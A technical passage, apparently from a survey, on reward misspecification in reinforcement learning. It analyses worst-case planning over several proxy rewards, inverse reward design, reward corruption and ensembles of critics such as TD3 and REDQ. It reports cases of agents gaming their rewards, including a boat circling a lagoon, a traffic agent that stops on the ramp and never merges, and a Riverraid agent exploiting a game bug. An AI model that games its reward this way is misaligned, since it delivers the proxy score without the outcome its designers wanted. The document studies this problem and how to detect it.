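If the true reward R is one of the k proxies, then the worst-case value W(π) is at most the true return J_R(π) for every policy π, because the minimum that defines W(π) includes J_R(π). A policy with W(π) = 7 therefore has a true return of at least 7, although some other policy might be much better.

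The floor also holds if the true reward is a weighted average of the proxies. Expected return is linear in the reward, so a policy's return under any such average is at least its lowest proxy return. For a single policy, it is enough that one proxy does not overestimate that policy's return, which is the condition Coste and colleagues state for reward models.

Three plans show the floor holding and then failing.

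| Plan | Proxy 1 | Proxy 2 | Minimum | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the honest plan | 8 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| B | 12 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 11 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

If only A and B are available, the argument for using several proxies holds. An agent that maximizes proxy 1 alone picks B and gets a true return of 2. Proxy 2 does not share the flaw that B exploits, so an agent that maximizes the minimum over the proxies picks A and gets a true return of 8.

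Plan C exploits an error shared by both proxies, which overrate it by 10 and 9. Taking the minimum removes only the difference of 1, so it still selects C, as would averaging the two proxies. C's true return is 1, slightly worse than the result of using proxy 1 alone. Adding ten more proxies that all rated C at 10 or more would not change the choice, but adding one that gave A a score of 6 and C a score of 3 would correct it.

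The true returns of 8, 2 and 1 are not a weighted average of the two columns, since every such average gives C at least 10. The example doesn't contradict the floor because it violates the condition the floor depends on, though neither column shows any sign of the violation.

The comparison also requires a common zero point. Adding 10 to every score from proxy 2 doesn't change its ranking of the plans, but the minima become 8, 12 and 11, so the agent now selects B. A designer who combines proxies therefore has to decide what counts as the same amount of reward under each. This decision doesn't arise when all the critics are trained on one reward.

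### A minimum over returns and a minimum at each step

The table uses the minimum of the complete returns across proxies. An agent could instead take the lowest proxy reward at each step and add these up. Suppose a plan has two steps, which proxy 1 scores at 5 and 0 and proxy 2 scores at 0 and 5. The plan's return is 5 under both proxies, so the minimum over returns is 5. The lowest reward at each step is 0, so the sum of the stepwise minimums is 0.

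The stepwise sum can never exceed the minimum over returns, so it is the more cautious rule. It is also safe under a weaker condition. It remains a lower bound on the true return as long as, at each step, at least one proxy does not overestimate the reward, even if that proxy changes from step to step. However, it can reject plans that are acceptable under every proxy. It is easier to compute because the lowest proxy reward in each state is an ordinary reward function that a standard algorithm can maximize. The minimum over returns does not split up by state in this way.

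Clipped double Q-learning also takes a minimum at every step, but over value estimates that share a single reward. The argument for several proxies requires a different algorithm, which replaces that reward with minᵢ Rᵢ(s, a).

### Where the set of rewards could come from

The guarantee now rests on having a set that contains the true reward. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose a way to build one from a single proxy. They treat the proxy as evidence about what the designer wants, to be read in the light of the environment for which the designer wrote it. A designer is likely to write a proxy that leads to good behaviour in that training environment. Formally,

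P(proxy | true reward w) ∝ exp(β V),

where V is the true return, under w, of the behaviour that the proxy produces in training, and β expresses how competent the designer is. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability distribution over possible true rewards. The agent draws a sample of rewards from the distribution and plans for the worst of them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a small grid world called Lavaland. The designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training map is 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, so the designer doesn't think of lava when writing the proxy reward. About 5 percent of the test map is lava. In training, a reward that heavily penalizes lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behaviour, so the proxy gives no reason to prefer either. Both rewards therefore stay in the set, and a robot that plans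 for the worst case goes around the lava, while one that takes the proxy literally may drive through it.

In a second version, the robot has two sensors that always agree in training. On the test map, one sensor reads lava as the target and the other reads it as grass. The robot that plans for the worst case heads for the real target, where both sensors agree. In a harder version, the robot has no indicator for lava and gets only 50 raw measurements for each cell. Planning for the worst case still avoids lava when the designer's proxy is a linear function of these measurements. All methods do much worse when the proxy depends on a classifier whose only classes are dirt, grass and target, because it can misclassify lava as the target.

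Taking the worst case at each step was also substantially more robust than taking it over the whole path. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this is because the sample of rewards was limited. The whole-path version needs a single sampled reward that penalizes every type of terrain, while the stepwise version only needs each type to be penalized by some reward in the sample. They also found that the choice of zero point mattered, and that the average features from the training map worked best.

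The method works because the sampled rewards disagree in situations where the designer had no occasion to check the proxy. An ensemble of critics has no information about which situations those are. But the method assumes that the proxy worked in training. In CoastRunners, the lagoon was part of the game in which the agent trained, so inverse reward design would treat the boat's circling as evidence that the designer wanted circling. Planning for the worst case among the sampled rewards would not protect against it. This is an inference from the formula, since Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not test that case.

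*Inverse Reward Design* lists other limits of its method. The robot avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a pot of gold, as readily as it avoids lava. The prior must give some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. If the robot described terrain only by its colour values, probably no linear reward would come close. The paper's model of the designer's mistakes also leaves out systematic bias.

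*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the method to several proxies, one for each training environment. It assumes that the proxies are conditionally independent given the true reward, so each one provides separate evidence about that reward. A designer who forgets the same thing in every environment would violate this assumption.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, define a set of rewards more geometrically. They describe a policy by its *occupancy measure* η, which records how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The return is the sum of the rewards weighted by these frequencies. A reward function can then be pictured as a direction, and the difference between a proxy and the true reward as an angle. If the angle is zero, both rank all policies alike. The designer supplies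 θ, the largest angle thought possible, and the agent plans for the worst reward of a given size within that angle of the proxy.

Karwowski and colleagues prove that this amounts to maximizing

η∥ − tan(θ) η⊥

if the proxy has length 1. Here η∥ is the component of η along the proxy's direction, and η⊥ is the length of the component at right angles to it. The proxy is indifferent to the second component, but a slightly different reward could count all of it against the agent. At θ = 10° the agent pays 0.18 for each unit of it, and at 60° it pays 1.73. Every local maximum of this objective is also a global one, so an optimizer cannot get trapped at an inferior solution.

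They use the same set to derive a rule that stops training on the proxy as soon as further progress could lower the return under some reward in the set. They acknowledge that if θ is too small and the true reward lies outside the set, the rule may in the worst case allow as much damage as unrestricted optimization. They suggest estimating θ from the amount of training data or from costly expert judgements. An estimate based on the amount of data can miss a bias in the labels, as the length example illustrates.

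### Whether to expect realizability

Abram Demski's essay *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019) examines whether an agent can escape Goodhart's law by staying uncertain about its objective and weighing the candidates by their probability. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Demski argues that this approach works if the true objective is among the candidates and has more than negligible weight, but that nobody can safely assume this about human values. If all the candidates share an error, an agent that optimizes their average will exploit it.

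Stuart Armstrong is more hopeful, arguing that designers know a good deal about how proxies fail even when they cannot write down the true objective. For instance, they know that any one good thing tends to have diminishing returns. An agent whose uncertainty reflected such knowledge would avoid pushing one quantity to an extreme at the expense of everything else. Both men discuss averages over objectives, but their dispute also applies to minima. In the three-plan example, Armstrong's reply helps if the designer's background knowledge counts against C in particular. A general belief that proxies are unreliable counts against A as well and leaves the choice unchanged.

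A set of rewards that nearly contains the true reward is not guaranteed to be good enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that for any amount of misspecification, however small, some proxy is catastrophic to optimize. The paper adds that the proxy constructed in the proof is not a natural one, and that under strong conditions the most natural proxies should be well aligned. The theorem therefore does not show that small misspecifications usually lead to bad outcomes.

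### When every proxy omits the same thing

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses one common way for a set to miss the true reward. A person cares about L attributes of the world, and utility increases with each of them, but the machine's proxy includes only some. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute means lowering another. If the machine's optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the machine could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes.

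The harm from optimizing a proxy depends on how low the attributes omitted from it can fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimization eventually pushes utility below any chosen level under two conditions. First, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Second, for every utility level, the feasible states with at least that much utility must form a closed and bounded set, so that no attribute can grow or fall without limit while utility stays above that level. They also prove that without the second condition, the guarantee of harm fails for some proxy.

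The theorem is about a single proxy, but it also covers the minimum of several proxies if they all increase with the same attributes and omit the others. Their minimum then increases with those attributes and omits the others too, so it is itself an incomplete proxy and the theorem applies unchanged.

A set of proxies does better when its members omit different attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the attributes, and their squares may add up to at most 100, so the best possible utility is 20, with every attribute at 5. To keep the harm finite, suppose that no attribute can fall below zero. Each set of proxies below leads to a different utility.

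| What the agent maximizes | Resulting utility |
|---|---|
| Revenue + engagement | 14.1 |
| Revenue + engagement + diversity | 17.3 |
| Minimum of (revenue + engagement + diversity) and (revenue + engagement + well-being) | 19.0 |
| All four attributes | 20 |

In the third row, each proxy omits something the other includes, and taking the minimum of the two recovers much of the loss. Utility improves because the second proxy includes well-being. A second copy of the first proxy would have left the utility at 17.3.

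Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that when a designer can't list every attribute in advance, letting a person revise the proxy as the world changes can lead to better outcomes than any fixed incomplete proxy.

### When any reward might be corrupt

Enlarging a set of possible reward functions that is too small can make a strong worst-case guarantee impossible. In a model by Everitt and colleagues, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1 and an observed reward, which some unknown corruption may have altered. They prove that if every true reward function and every kind of corruption is possible, then the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy.

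This proof, like Afrin and Shihab's proof about judges, pairs each world with a second world that produces the same observations. A state with true reward r in the first world has true reward 1 − r in the second, and a different corruption hides the change. The agent behaves the same in both worlds, so its true returns over 100 steps add up to 100 across the two, for example 90 in one and 10 in the other.

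Everitt and colleagues illustrate the result with a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and gives it the maximum reward. A cautious robot might avoid the shower and bake cakes instead, but as far as it can tell, the reward for cakes could be the corrupt one. Maximizing the worst-case return does not help, because the true reward could be zero everywhere, which gives every policy a worst-case return of zero. The set of possible reward functions must contain the true one but be small enough for the worst case to distinguish good policies from bad ones.

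Everitt and colleagues make the problem easier by assuming that the designer can identify a set of safe states, such as a laboratory, where the reward is certainly correct, and that only a limited number of the other states can be corrupt. They show that even under these assumptions, an agent that uses Bayes' rule to reason about the corruption can suffer nearly the largest possible regret.

Two further measures do help. The first is *quantilization*, in which the agent chooses at random among options with high observed reward instead of always taking the highest. This gives some protection if states with high true reward greatly outnumber the corrupt ones. The second is richer data. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns about a state's reward only by visiting it, so a fault in that state also corrupts the evidence about it. If the agent can also learn about the state from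 elsewhere, such as a supervisor's assessment or stories about how people behave, disagreement between the sources can expose the fault. Everitt and colleagues find that such data can sometimes overcome systematic sensor errors completely.

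## Experiments in which the training reward is also the score

The proofs about pessimism do not cover taking the minimum over neural-network critics, so the evidence for that method is experimental. It is strong, at least for simulated robots. But the researchers scored each agent with the reward it had trained on, so their results are evidence about value estimation error, not reward misspecification.

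### Measuring a critic's bias

Measuring overestimation requires the true value of a policy, which nobody can calculate exactly for a simulated robot. Fujimoto and colleagues estimated it by running the current policy for 1,000 episodes, starting from states in the agent's stored experience, and averaging the discounted returns. They also averaged the critic's estimates over 10,000 states. The difference between the two averages is the critic's mean bias.

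"Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods" compared the critic's value estimates with the policy's actual discounted returns over one million training steps on two simulated MuJoCo tasks, Hopper and Walker2d. Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), an earlier actor-critic method with a single critic, clearly overestimated its returns. The clipped target, which uses the lower of two critics' estimates, greatly reduced the overestimation.

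The trial runs are scored with the training reward, so their average return estimates Q_R + M, the true value plus the accumulated reward error. Subtracting this average from the critic's estimate leaves only the estimation error. This is the right quantity for studying overestimation, but it excludes reward error, so a critic trained on a badly wrong reward can have a measured bias of zero.

### Scores with and without the minimum

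Fujimoto and colleagues combined the clipped target with two other changes to DDPG in an algorithm called Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic policy gradient (TD3). TD3 updates the actor once for every two critic updates, so that the critics' errors can shrink before the actor changes. It also adds a little random noise to the action in the target, so that a narrow false peak in the value estimate has less influence.

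They tested TD3 on seven MuJoCo tasks, with ten random seeds per task and one million steps per run. Every 5,000 steps they measured the average return over ten episodes. They used the standard tasks "with no modifications to the environment or reward". For four of the tasks they also reported what happens when parts of the algorithm change. These scores are averages over the last ten evaluations:

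| Method | Ant | Walker2d | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 4,185 | 4,565 | 3,305 | 9,533 |
| TD3 without the minimum | 850 | 2,579 | 1,837 | 9,793 |
| TD3 with double Q-learning instead | 2,446 | 3,100 | 1,774 | 9,434 |
| TD3 with the target network as second estimate | 1,092 | 3,117 | 2,156 | 10,307 |
| Retuned DDPG | 564 | 2,362 | 1,062 | 8,401 |
| Retuned DDPG plus the minimum | 3,819 | 3,979 | 1,134 | 6,470 |

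Without the minimum, TD3 scored about 80 percent lower on Ant, a four-legged robot, and more than 40 percent lower on Walker2d and Hopper. On HalfCheetah it scored 260 points higher, but this is probably noise. The full method's peak scores on that task had a standard deviation of about 860 across seeds, so two averages of ten runs could easily differ by 260. The 3,335-point drop on Ant is far too large to be noise.

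The last two rows show the minimum without TD3's other two changes. The minimum still made a large difference on Ant and Walker2d, but it made hardly any on Hopper and lowered the HalfCheetah score by almost 2,000. Underestimation is known to reduce exploration, which might explain the drop, but the experiment did not test this.

### A second estimate too close to the first

The fourth row of the table shows results for a way to get a second estimate that takes less computation. Many algorithms already keep a *target network*, a slowly updated copy of the critic, because training is more stable when the targets do not shift at every step. Double DQN, which works well on Atari video games, uses this copy as the second estimator in double Q-learning.

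Fujimoto and colleagues found that this helped little in an actor-critic method, where the policy changes slowly. The measured overestimation was similar to DDPG's. The copy follows the critic closely, so when the actor moves towards an action that the critic overrates, the copy usually overrates it too and doesn't provide an independent second estimate. In TD3, each update moves the copy's weights 0.5 percent of the way towards the critic's, so 138 updates remove about half of an existing difference between them.

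Double Q-learning with two actors and two separately trained critics computes each critic's target from the other critic's estimate. This reduced overestimation but did not eliminate it, because the two critics are not fully independent. On Ant, this version scored almost three times as much as TD3 without the minimum over its two critics, but well below full TD3.

The target-network version has the highest HalfCheetah score in the table. Lower bias therefore does not always lead to higher return, even when the reward is assumed to be correct.

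### Ten critics and a minimum over two

*Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduced REDQ, which trains ten critics but takes the minimum over only two of them, drawn at random for each update. The actor trains on the average of all ten. REDQ makes 20 updates for every step in the environment. The paper compares it with soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular method that combines the two-critic minimum with a bonus for varied behaviour and makes one update per step.

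REDQ learned much faster than SAC. It reached a score of 5,000 on Ant in 153,000 steps, while SAC needed 771,000. On a simulated humanoid, the figures were 255,000 and 945,000. To check whether REDQ's extra updates explained the difference, Chen and colleagues ran SAC with 20 updates per step, and it did poorly on both robots. An ensemble of ten critics that used their average in the target instead of a minimum did better, but still learned significantly more slowly than REDQ.

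Chen and colleagues also improved on how Fujimoto and colleagues had measured bias. They compared estimates with discounted returns at each state and action the policy visited, and reported both the mean and the standard deviation of the errors. The mean alone does not show whether a critic ranks actions correctly. A critic that overestimates every action by 10 has a large mean bias but still ranks them correctly. If two actions are worth 10 and 9, a critic that underestimates the first by 1 and overestimates the second by 1 has zero mean bias but ranks the worse action higher. On Ant, the averaging ensemble had a mean bias slightly closer to zero than REDQ's, but its errors varied more across states and actions, and it learned more slowly.

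REDQ does not take the minimum over all ten critics because including more critics in the minimum lowers the value estimate. A version of the dice game illustrates this. Two actions are each worth 3.5, and the agent rolls several dice for each action, counts only the lowest, and picks the action with the higher result. The winning figure averages 4.47 with one die per action, 3.30 with two, and 2.64 with three. Chen and colleagues prove that, when the critics' errors are independent and average to zero, the expected bias falls as more critics enter the minimum but does not depend on the total number of critics. REDQ can therefore use a large ensemble to steady the estimate without pushing it lower. On Ant, a minimum over more than three critics made the estimates so low that learning became unstable.

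The independence assumption is generous, because REDQ trains all ten critics towards the same target. The theorem does not depend on the reward, because it cancels when Chen and colleagues subtract the target that perfect value estimates would have produced.

### Hundreds of critics on recorded data

Offline agents can benefit from taking the minimum over far more critics. An and colleagues extended SAC's minimum from two critics to N and tested the result on 18 datasets from D4RL, a standard collection of recorded robot data. The datasets covered three robots, and their data sources ranged from random behaviour to expert policies. D4RL scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert trained online gets 100.

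Ordinary SAC, which has two critics, averaged 16.2, while the version with N critics averaged 84.5. Conservative Q-Learning, the previous leading method, which directly lowers the estimates for actions outside the data, averaged 73.7. The improvement from adding critics was especially large on Hopper data from a mediocre policy, where two critics scored 0.8 and the larger ensemble scored 100.3. The agent thus matched the online expert using data from a policy about a third as good. Extra critics did not help on random HalfCheetah data, where SAC scored 29.7 and the larger ensemble scored 28.0.

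On the Hopper datasets, the added term that pushes the critics' gradients apart cut the number of critics from between 200 and 500 to fewer than 50. The average score over the 18 datasets rose slightly, to 85.2. Diversity made a bigger difference when data were scarce. On a task in which a robotic hand manipulates a pen, with only 25 human demonstrations (about 5,000 transitions), the plain ensemble scored 9.5, imitating the demonstrations scored 25.8, and the diversified ensemble scored 52.1. These results support the view that the benefit comes from disagreement between critics, and that adding critics is an inefficient way to increase it.

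Hundreds of critics can help an offline agent, but four are too many for an online agent on Ant. The most likely reason is that a heavy penalty protects an offline agent from errors it could never correct, but keeps an online agent from trying unfamiliar actions and learning from the results. The algorithms also differ in other ways, such as the number of updates per step, so the comparison does not isolate this cause.

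### Disagreement under a shared target

REDQ and the methods of An and colleagues train every critic towards the same target. Ghasemipour and colleagues showed how this can turn the penalty into a bonus. Sharing a target also makes an ensemble's members less independent than they look.

Suppose two critics value a state at 15 and 5 because neither has been trained on much data about it. A second state leads to it with no reward on the way, and γ is 0.9. If each critic trains on its own estimate, they value the second state at 13.5 and 4.5, so they still disagree one step earlier. If both train on the shared minimum, they both value the second state at 4.5, even though its value depends on a state with little data. The minimum is 4.5 in either case, so the agent loses nothing in this small example, but it would be a mistake to treat the critics' agreement as a sign of confidence.

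Fujimoto and colleagues' proof that clipped double Q-learning converges depends on the same effect. The proof covers the case in which each critic is a table with one entry per state and action. When both critics move towards the same target, each update multiplies the difference between them by 1 − α, where α is the learning rate. At a constant rate of 0.1, the difference shrinks to about 1 percent of its initial size after 44 updates. If the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rate falls at a suitable pace, both critics converge to the optimal value function.

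The convergence proof for clipped double Q-learning takes the reward as given. If the agent trains on a proxy, its value estimates converge to the optimal value function for the proxy. So in the one setting where the algorithm is proved to converge, the pessimism disappears in the limit and the agent optimizes the proxy perfectly.

The formula that Ghasemipour and colleagues derived for very wide networks separates the reward from the penalty even more clearly. The recorded rewards affect only the ensemble's mean, while the penalty depends on the critics' random starting weights, the states and actions in the data, the policy and the discount factor. Replacing every proxy reward in the dataset with the true one would therefore leave the penalty unchanged if the policy stayed fixed. This holds for both shared and separate targets.

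Separate targets make the penalty a better measure of uncertainty about value. Ghasemipour and colleagues used them in an algorithm called Model Standard-deviation Gradients, which matched the best earlier methods on standard offline tasks and clearly beat them on the harder mazes. They also tried substitutes, developed for supervised learning, that take less computation than a full ensemble. These were competitive on the simpler tasks but failed on the difficult ones.

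### Critic pessimism in 2025 and 2026

The two-critic minimum is still a common starting point, though researchers continue to argue about how much to subtract. Soffair and Katz (2026), in *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures*, keep the minimum and subtract a further penalty:

y = r + γ[min Q_i(s′, a′) − ασ],

where σ is the standard deviation of the critics' estimates and α sets the strength. Since σ is never negative, this target is never higher than the ordinary clipped one. With two critics, σ is half the gap between them, if one divides by the number of critics when computing it. At α = 0.2, the total penalty is then 0.6 times the gap, up from 0.5 in the clipped target.

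Soffair and Katz tested four values of α on six MuJoCo tasks with five seeds each. The largest average improvements, 18.5 percent over TD3 and 18.8 percent over SAC, came at α = 0.2. They averaged the best scores, which probably inflates every method's results a little, since the best of many noisy measurements tends to be too high.

Hwang and Hong went in the other direction in 2025 and replaced the minimum with a blend:

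y = r + γ[(1 − ω)Q(s′, a′) + ωV(s′)].

V is a deliberately low estimate of the state's value, and ω, between 0 and 1, sets the degree of caution. A separate network learns V from the critic's values for different actions, using a loss that penalizes overestimates more heavily than underestimates. In Hwang and Hong's example setting, the penalty for an overestimate is 99 times that for an underestimate of the same size. For four equally common actions that the critic values at 10, 8, 6 and 0, V would be about 0.24. With ω = 0.1, the blend of V and the critic's value for the best action would be about 9.0. The caution comes from the spread of values across actions, so it does not depend on differences between two critics' estimates. Hwang and Hong report better and more stable results than the baseline algorithms on MuJoCo tasks.

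Their argument against a fixed minimum has precedents. Ren and colleagues added a lower bound on the target to stop double Q-learning from settling on values that are too low, and reported significant gains on Atari games. *Learning Pessimism for Reinforcement Learning* sets the penalty to β times the average gap between critics. With two critics, β = 0.5 gives the ordinary minimum. The paper argues that no fixed penalty can keep the estimated bias near zero throughout training, so its algorithm adjusts β as training proceeds. The algorithm reached a score of 5,000 on the humanoid task more than nine times as fast as SAC.

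Two recent papers use TD3 and SAC as baselines. This suggests that taking the minimum of two critics' estimates is still a standard choice but that few consider it optimal, though two papers are a small sample of a large field. In both papers' targets, the reward r is still outside the brackets, so neither target corrects errors in r.

### One reward for training and scoring

The minimum raised TD3's score on Ant by 3,335 points. That score is the return under the training reward, J_p = J_R + M, and the experiment has no second measurement to show how much of the gain was in the true return J_R and how much was in the misspecification M.

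The benchmark task is to earn as much of the specified reward as possible, so the training reward is the true reward, M is zero by definition, and no division is necessary. But if an engineer uses the same task to develop a gait for a real robot, and the reward leaves out wear on the joints, M is no longer zero, although every number in the table stays the same. A higher score from an improved critic could then reflect a better gait or one that wears out the joints faster.

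The boat race shows that this is a practical concern. The agent that circled in the lagoon would look successful in a table of returns, and a second algorithm that circled more efficiently would look like an improvement. The agent's failure was visible in what the boat did on the course.

D4RL's scale does not solve the problem, because its endpoints are also returns under the training reward. An "expert" is a policy that earns a high return under that reward. If the expert had learned an exploit during online training, a score of 100 would mean exploiting the reward as successfully as the expert did.

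The critics estimate discounted returns, whereas the scores that Chen and colleagues and An and colleagues report are undiscounted. An agent that gives up later reward for earlier reward can therefore do well in training and less well in evaluation. But both returns use the same reward at each step, so an error in that reward affects both. Detecting such an error requires also computing the return from a reward that the agent did not train on.

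## Wrong rewards with little or no value estimation error

To isolate the effect of a wrong reward, an experiment needs a separate true reward for scoring the agent and values that are close to exact. Karwowski and colleagues had both because they used decision problems small enough to solve by calculation. Their agents know how the environment works and do not have to learn values from samples, so a fall in true return can be traced to the proxy reward.

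### Small problems with computed values

Karwowski and colleagues used *value iteration*, which repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to a table of values until the values change by less than a threshold, in this case 0.001. If this threshold applies to the largest change in any value, the remaining error is at most about 0.1 at γ = 0.99 and 0.01 at γ = 0.9.

The problems included grids of up to 14 by 14 cells, grids with a cliff that the agent might slip off, branching trees of decisions, and problems of up to 512 states with random transitions. For each problem, Karwowski and colleagues drew two random reward functions. They used the first as the true reward and made ten proxies by gradually blending it into the second.

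The distance between a proxy and the true reward was the angle between them, after removing the parts of each reward that cannot change the ranking of policies. For example, adding 1 to every reward in a task that never ends raises every policy's return equally, so it should not count as a difference. Two random rewards are usually almost at right angles if there are many states, so the blends covered a wide range of distances.

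The *optimization pressure* is how strictly the agent pursues the proxy. In one version of the experiment, the agent picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the action's optimal value under the proxy. If one of two actions is worth 1 more than the other, the agent picks it 73 percent of the time at α = 1 and 99.995 percent of the time at α = 0.1. The experiment defines the pressure as e^(−α), which approaches 1 as α approaches zero. The Q values are the same at every pressure, so worsening estimates cannot explain a fall in true return. A second version, which gives the agent a bonus for varied behaviour and then reduces the bonus, had similar results.

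Karwowski and colleagues rescaled the true return so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. They then measured the drop from the highest true return at any pressure to the true return at full pressure. This drop was above zero in 19.3 percent of 30,400 data points, and small drops were more common than large ones.

That percentage is not an estimate for real projects, since nobody designs a reward by blending random numbers. Proxies at a larger angle from the true reward tended to produce larger drops (a correlation of 0.29), and their true return tended to peak at a lower pressure. Drops were also slightly larger when γ was closer to 1. The number of states made no significant difference, so the effect does not seem limited to the very smallest problems.

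### Why the true return turns down

The geometric explanation again treats a reward as a direction in the space of occupancy measures, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state. The frequencies that an agent can achieve form a region with flat sides, and each corner corresponds to a policy that never randomizes. An optimizer that starts inside the region first moves in the proxy's direction. It reaches a side when the frequency of some action in some state falls to zero. It then follows that side in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest.

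Suppose the region is a flat map, the proxy reward points due north, and the true reward points 45 degrees east of north. If both rewards have length 1, each unit of distance north raises the true return by 0.71. The optimizer then reaches a side of the region that runs 0.8 west for every 0.6 north. Each unit along this side raises the proxy return by 0.6 and lowers the true return by 0.14. If the true reward were only 20 degrees east of north, the same move would raise the true return by 0.29.

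Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy return never rises faster later on the path of steepest ascent than it did earlier. As the rise slows, the path turns further from the proxy's direction and becomes more likely to lower the true return. This explains why the true return drops at high optimization pressure, and why it drops more when the proxy is further from the true reward. The proof is about steepest ascent, but they expect most training algorithms to follow a roughly similar path.

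The turn comes from limits on what the agent can do, so an agent with perfect critics would make the same turn.

### What early stopping gains and costs

This geometry leads to Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule, which assumes that the true reward belongs to a set of possible rewards within an angle θ of the proxy. For a proxy of length 1, training should stop when the proxy return gained per unit of distance falls below sin θ. On the map, the gain along the side is 0.6. At θ = 45° the limit is 0.71, so the agent stops when it reaches the side. At θ = 20° the limit is 0.34, so the agent continues along the side.

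In the experiments, the rule prevented the drop in every case but often stopped too soon. On average, it lost about 10 percent of the true reward in the problems with random transitions, 20 percent in the trees and 44 percent in the cliff grids. This happens because the rule is designed to prevent a drop under every possible true reward within the angle θ. If the true reward on the map had pointed north-west instead of north-east, each unit along the side would have raised the true return by 0.99, and the agent would have missed that gain.

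Among the runs with a drop, early stopping did better the larger the drop was. The line that Karwowski and colleagues fitted to these runs reaches zero loss at a drop of about 0.21. So on average, early stopping beat full optimization only when full optimization would have lowered the true return by more than a fifth of the range of true returns, though individual runs varied widely around that line.

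The experimenters knew θ exactly because they had made both rewards. A designer would have to estimate it. An ensemble of critics would not help, because all its members train on the proxy, while θ measures how far the proxy is from the true reward.

### More capable agents with wrong rewards

Neural-network agents in more realistic simulations can show the same pattern. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine wrong rewards across four environments: road traffic, the response to a COVID epidemic, the Atari game Riverraid and insulin dosing for a diabetic patient. They trained agents on each wrong reward and scored them with the true reward.

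These agents learn their value estimates, so the estimates have some error. But the traffic and epidemic agents used *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), and the Atari agents used the related method IMPALA. In both methods, the critic estimates the value of a state under the current policy, and training makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the critic expected. The actor does not search for the action that the critic rates highest, the step that leads to overestimation in DDPG. The insulin agent used SAC and has to be considered separately.

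Pan and colleagues varied capability by changing the number of network parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, always keeping the actor and critic equal in size.

| Environment | Fault in the proxy | True reward fell | Abrupt shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
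| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Added penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

The proxy lowered the true reward in only one of the four cases where it gave the right considerations the wrong weights, but in four of the five where it measured the wrong thing, or measured the right thing in only part of the environment. Nine proxies are too few for this to be more than a hint.

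In one traffic task, a car controlled by the agent has to merge onto a highway. The true reward includes commuting time, but the proxy uses average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Large networks stopped the car on the ramp and never merged. Suppose that merging slows all 20 cars to 9 metres per second. If one car stands still and the other 19 drive at 10, the average is 9.5, so the proxy return is higher even though the stopped car never arrives.

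In the epidemic task, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller one. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, which was good for health and the economy. But the political cost, which the proxy reward left out, was high because strict rules were in force when the public could see few signs of infection.

Pan and colleagues call an abrupt change of this kind a *phase transition*. It is hard to predict from the behaviour of smaller networks, so a developer who extrapolated from them would expect the true reward to keep rising. The geometry of Karwowski and colleagues suggests one possible reason, which Pan and colleagues did not test. The best policies lie at corners of the region, and a slightly stronger optimizer may reach a different corner, where the policy behaves very differently.

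The proxies were not obviously bad either. In most of the cases that Pan and colleagues examined, the proxy and true returns were clearly positively correlated across episodes, even for trained agents that exploited the proxy. The exception was average speed in the merging task, where the correlation was negative.

Capability also increases with longer training and finer control over actions. In Riverraid, when the proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement, larger networks did not lower the true reward, but longer training did, after an initial period in which both rewards rose. In the traffic task, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward and left the proxy reward about the same. The penalty for shooting in Riverraid was also more harmful than it appears in the table. Larger networks generally survived longer and scored more points, but some agents found a bug that holds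 the plane still at the start of the level, where it can stay alive without shooting.

Pan and colleagues tried to detect such policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy that people had checked. Their detectors rated a bad policy as more suspect than an acceptable one between 45 and 89 percent of the time, while guessing would do so 50 percent of the time. Each detector fell below 60 percent on at least one task.

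These experiments show that an agent can exploit a reward without the value overestimation that the two-critic minimum was designed to correct. They do not separate the effect of better value estimates from the effects of other sources of capability. A larger critic may well be more accurate, but Pan and colleagues did not measure its bias.

### The insulin agent and its critics

SAC is the only one of these algorithms that normally takes a minimum over critics. In *Soft Actor-Critic*, which Pan and colleagues cite for the method, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) train two critics and use the lower estimate in both the training target and the actor update. They found that SAC could learn difficult tasks with one critic, but that using two made training significantly faster.

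Pan and colleagues do not state how many critics their insulin agent had. The simulator came from *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (Fox, Lee and colleagues, 2020), whose equations for SAC contain a single critic. The insulin result therefore may or may not be a case of a two-critic agent with a wrong reward, and none of the other eight proxies involved a two-critic agent.

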